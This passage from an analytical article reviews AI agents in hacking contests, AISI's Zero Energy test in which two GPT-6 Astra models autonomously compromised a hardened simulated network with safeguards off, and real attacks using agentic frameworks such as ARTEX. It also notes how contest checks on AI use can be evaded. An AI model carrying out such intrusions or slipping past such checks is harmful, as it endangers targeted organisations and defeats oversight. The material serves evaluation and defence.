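The argument was premature when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made it, since a human team had just solved every challenge at NeuroGrid and no agent had. It is also unclear why attack/defence contests would stay hard for agents for long. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that these contests test abilities that are uniquely human "for now", but Claude had already finished ahead of some student teams in two network-defence contests in early 2025. A contest that runs all night and rewards fast repairs should suit agents well.

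Hack The Box replied to this kind of criticism in May 2026 with *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead*. The company concedes that a challenge is no longer enough to measure advanced skill if a model can solve it by reading the source code. It proposes building harder contests and using them to measure how well people work with AI. It would record how many wrong flags a team submitted, what the team spent on models, and which tasks needed an expert to step in. These measurements are sensible and would have settled several of the open questions about NeuroGrid.

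The article's evidence is less convincing. Its main example is the UK Financial Services Hackathon of late April 2026, where the top two teams solved 74 of 76 challenges and the third solved 73. One hard challenge went unsolved by humans and agents alike, yet Hack The Box presents it as the kind of problem on which a skilled human can still beat autonomous tools. The winners were two people, a machine learning specialist and a senior penetration tester, who ran several agents at once. That two people solved nearly every challenge suggests that the agents did much of the work, though both people were evidently skilled and there was no comparison with either working alone.

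The company also says demand from employers is strong, citing 3.5 times as many company CTFs. The figures end in 2025, before agents were good enough to make many employers reconsider.

Tang and colleagues instead advise organisers against making challenges obscure, because this drives away the people a contest is supposed to teach. They recommend challenges that require long interaction with a live system. Such challenges would have stopped the academic harnesses in their study, but not the strongest agent, which solved both web challenges in an average of eight minutes.

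### Limits on AI at Project Nightfall

Hack The Box says it will support contests that allow AI, ban it, or assess how people and AI work together. The platform can't enforce a ban on AI by itself, although a ban is the simplest rule to write.

The company tried a compromise for its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a free contest for business teams called Project Nightfall. The event ran from 15 to 20 May, with up to 30 players per team. Its "Hybrid Mode" let players use AI as an assistant but banned them from leaving a model to run unattended or using one for even semi-autonomous solving.

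Hack The Box relied on review after the fact to enforce the rules. It treated the leaderboard as provisional and reserved the right to look for suspicious timing and patterns of progress. It could ask shortlisted teams to write up selected challenges, explain their reasoning or sit a short interview. A team that failed could lose its prize.

These checks are better than an honour system, but they have limits. They mainly deter teams in line for a prize, so a team in 60th place had little reason to worry about them. An interview shows whether someone understands a solution, but a good player can understand a solution that an agent wrote. Fast solves are ambiguous too, since very strong people also produce them.

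### Agents on the leading teams

In August 2026, Hack The Box published figures on the agents that took part. It counted 93 accounts designated for agents across 54 teams, of which 46 were active. The agent accounts made up 2.7% of registered accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags.

| Final rank | Teams with an agent account |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| 26–100 | 16 of 75 (21%) |
| Below 100 | 21 |

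Agent accounts were concentrated among the top teams. Hack The Box (2026) says in its press release that agents were "used by 68%" of the top 25 teams. This goes further than the data, because only half of the agent accounts were active and the company doesn't say how many of those belonged to the top 25. Some of the 17 teams with agent accounts may never have used them.

The 4.2% is also hard to interpret, because it counts flags by the account that submitted them. If a player had a model solve a challenge and then pasted in the flag, the flag counted as human. The event's rules gave teams a good reason to do this, so AI probably contributed to many more than 4.2% of the solves. It is also unclear how agent accounts were supposed to operate under rules that excluded semi-autonomous solving.

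#### Why the ranking doesn't show that agents helped

Teams chose whether to bring an agent, so the same self-selection problem arises here as at NeuroGrid. A well-funded team of experts is more likely to have an agent and also more likely to finish near the top.

Team size alone could produce some of the pattern, because larger teams tend to solve more and are more likely to include an agent by chance. If 2.7% of accounts belonged to agents and were spread randomly across teams, a two-account team would have about a 5% chance of including one, a 20-account team about 42%, and a team with the maximum of 30 accounts about 56%. Even the highest of these is below the 68% in the top 25, so size can't account for all of it. Skill, money or the agents themselves must explain the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

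The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from two in 2024 and three in 2025 to 15 in 2026, even though the set of challenges had grown, according to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*. Agents probably helped, but they may not explain the whole increase. The 15 teams presumably took the first 15 places. Since 17 of the top 25 had an agent account, at least seven of the 15 would have had one, but as many as eight could have solved every challenge without one. That would still be more than twice the total for 2025, although those teams could have used AI in other ways. The challenges also changed from year to year and may have become easier to finish.

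The change in solve times fits the AI explanation less well. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the event in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. About 80% of the improvement came in the first year, but agents improved greatly in the second. The second year's gain may be larger than it looks, because teams that keep solving hard challenges until the end raise the median with their late solves. Hack The Box calls AI a leading accelerator but also lists better preparation, reusable tools and familiarity with the platform as likely causes.

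Some coverage mistakenly credited Project Nightfall with NeuroGrid's top scores of 36 for people and 32 for agents. The brief contains both sets of results, so they are easy to confuse, but Help Net Security correctly reported them separately. The scores can't be Project Nightfall's because it had more than 40 challenges and 15 teams solved them all. Project Nightfall had no separate contest for human-only teams, so there is no new score to compare with NeuroGrid's.

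### A hardened network falls to two models

By late 2026, the best evidence on agents' hacking ability came from official tests on simulated networks. In April, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed a much harder simulated attack.

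Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, and its individual machines have automated protection. The models started with no login credentials, on a computer with standard hacking tools. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research network. Unlike a CTF challenge, the network had no planted weakness, so there might have been no way in.

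| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

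Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier simulated networks.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally block much of this work. Nobody was monitoring the network, so the models could operate for 15 hours without having to avoid detection. A mistake in the router's settings also let them pose as machines already inside the network and skip the first stage of the attack. Help Net Security adds that AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation.

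Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The router mistake matters less than it might seem, because attackers often get a foothold inside a network, for example through a stolen password. The biggest remaining uncertainty is how the models would do against people who notice and respond.

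### Which NeuroGrid results newer models have overtaken

Zero Energy is strong evidence against Hack The Box's claim that a "Creativity Moat" protects human hackers. No agent at NeuroGrid solved the bank challenge, which had a third flaw that diemoeve found by experiment. A year later, models designed their own experiments while attacking a network whose builders hadn't planned a way in.

Hack The Box had repeated a version of the claim in May 2026. It said models had made little progress on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that it had built and AISI had used, because the task required sustained context and repeated changes of approach. Zero Energy also required both. The general claim held for about six months, though models may still struggle with Cooling Tower itself, which seems to need more specialist knowledge.

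NeuroGrid's description of agents as tools that need human help is also out of date for this kind of work. An agent had already done well alone in the student contest, and the two Astra models worked unaided for many hours. AISI notes that a person steering the agent might improve the results further, but it didn't measure this.

Agents could almost certainly beat the best agent score of 32 out of 36 now, but nobody has published a run of the newest models on the same challenges. Such a run would prove less than it seems, because 0ca's transcripts and diemoeve's solutions have been public for about a year and a new model could have learned some of the answers in training. A fair rematch would need new challenges and new human competitors.

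The solve-rate and speed ratios are out of date for the same reason. They compare people with the agents that entrants could build in November 2025, mostly on models that are now several generations old. Today's agents would probably have a larger advantage over unaided people, but we can't reliably estimate how much larger from the old figures.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Real attackers have mostly used agents for much simpler work than Zero Energy. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses that security testers built for authorised work. ARTEX, the framework that drew the most attention, was reportedly involved in a break-in at the European Commission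 in October. Attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses involved were new, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker didn't already have. The agents were faster and cheaper than people, searched more thoroughly, and learned immediately from failed attempts. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the usual entry points as leaked or default passwords, badly protected connections between programs, and configuration mistakes.

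The NCSC gave no figures for the rise, at least in this coverage. Because the attacks are noisy and easier to recognise, the agency may be seeing a larger share of them than of quiet ones. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also said it had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). The security company Infrawatch had found the frameworks on 8,105 machines, although some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

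This pattern fits the NeuroGrid results, where the agents' percentage-point lead was largest on the very easy challenges. An attacker who can try easy attacks everywhere doesn't need to solve hard problems. Similarly, Florian Roth, a researcher at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's article that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. He says cheap agents can now examine a small organisation's forgotten websites and old code with some care.

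Jeopardy contests also have no defender, so an agent can favour speed over stealth. Current attack frameworks do the same, and the NCSC advises defenders to exploit this by planting fake credentials and other tripwires where no legitimate user would go. An agent that tries everything is likely to trigger one, which raises an alarm and wastes some of the agent's budget. The agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

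An early alarm helps only if someone acts on it. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline takes an hour, and some of these intrusions go from first access to stolen data in minutes. The NCSC expects defensive agents to become the best answer eventually but considers them too immature to rely on yet. For now, it wants organisations to focus on removing easy weaknesses before an attacker's agent finds them.
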